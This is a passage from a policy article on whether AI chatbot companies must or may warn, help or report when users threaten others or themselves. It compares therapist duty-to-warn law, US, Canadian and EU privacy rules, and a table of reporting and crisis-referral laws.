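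A therapist knows the patient and has professional standards for judging danger, whereas a company's reviewer usually has only a transcript. If the phrase "should determine" were applied to hundreds of millions of users, companies could be sued over any flag they left unread. That would add to their existing incentives to report too many people or to flag less.

The duty to warn may have backfired among therapists. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Differences between the states could explain part of the result, because legislators didn't adopt the laws at random. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that compulsory warnings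 save lives.

A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. It could apply only after a human reviewer has found a serious threat against an identifiable person, and protect companies that then warn the victim and the police. It would cover the Claude user who threatened Dario Amodei. It might not have covered Jesse Van Rootselaar, since there is no public evidence that her flagged messages in June 2025 named a victim. A duty broad enough for her case would have to cover many more people who never hurt anyone.

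### What privacy law allows

American law lets companies report emergencies more often than it requires them to. The Stored Communications Act generally bars communications providers from disclosing the contents of users' messages. It makes an exception if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure to the government without delay. The exception doesn't require the user to have tested boundaries repeatedly. Courts haven't settled how far the act covers conversations with a chatbot, where the company itself receives the messages.

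The emergency exception covers disclosures to government bodies, not to a friend or parent. OpenAI's alerts to trusted contacts avoid much of this problem because the user agrees to them in advance.

Providers covered by federal law must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it, but the law doesn't require them to search for it. If a law compelled companies to search all private chats for threats, a court might treat the companies as agents of the police and exclude evidence they gathered without a warrant, which could endanger prosecutions.

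Canada's federal privacy law also permits disclosure without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The organisation must generally inform the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. Privacy law therefore probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from reporting an emergency in British Columbia, but it permits such reports without requiring them. Even if the province wins its lawsuit, a court order would bind only OpenAI, and its competitors could still choose their own thresholds for reporting.

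In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats mental health information as especially sensitive. A company can share it with the user's explicit consent or, if the user is unable to consent, to protect someone's life. This makes messaging a contact the user chose in advance much easier to justify than messaging a relative unexpectedly. The GDPR also lets people see and correct data about themselves, which should include a mistaken safety summary. People can ask for human review of some fully automated decisions with serious effects, possibly including a permanent ban, so a user with no right to complain under the Digital Services Act may still be able to have a person review the decision.

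### Sanction, help or report

| Law | What triggers it | What the provider must or may do | Role of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 23 | Frequent, manifestly illegal content on a platform | Sanction: must warn, then suspend | Required |
| EU, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Report: must inform the authorities | None |
| California, SB 243 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Help: must refer to a crisis service | None |
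| New York | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Help: must refer to a crisis service | None |
| California, SB 1119 (Lecher) | A chatbot detects a minor's threat of self-harm | Help and report: must alert parents | Not required |
| California, therapists' duty | A patient's serious threat against an identifiable person | Report: should warn the victim and police | None |
| US, emergency disclosure | Good-faith belief in a danger of death or serious injury | Report: may inform the government | None |

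A user can easily fall outside all of these rules. If someone spends weeks trying to get weapon instructions but doesn't threaten anyone or publish anything illegal, the provider may have no legal duty to warn, help or report them. Under Article 18, European authorities might learn of the case if the requests made a reviewer suspect a planned attack. Otherwise the provider decides what happens under its own terms, including how many attempts are too many.
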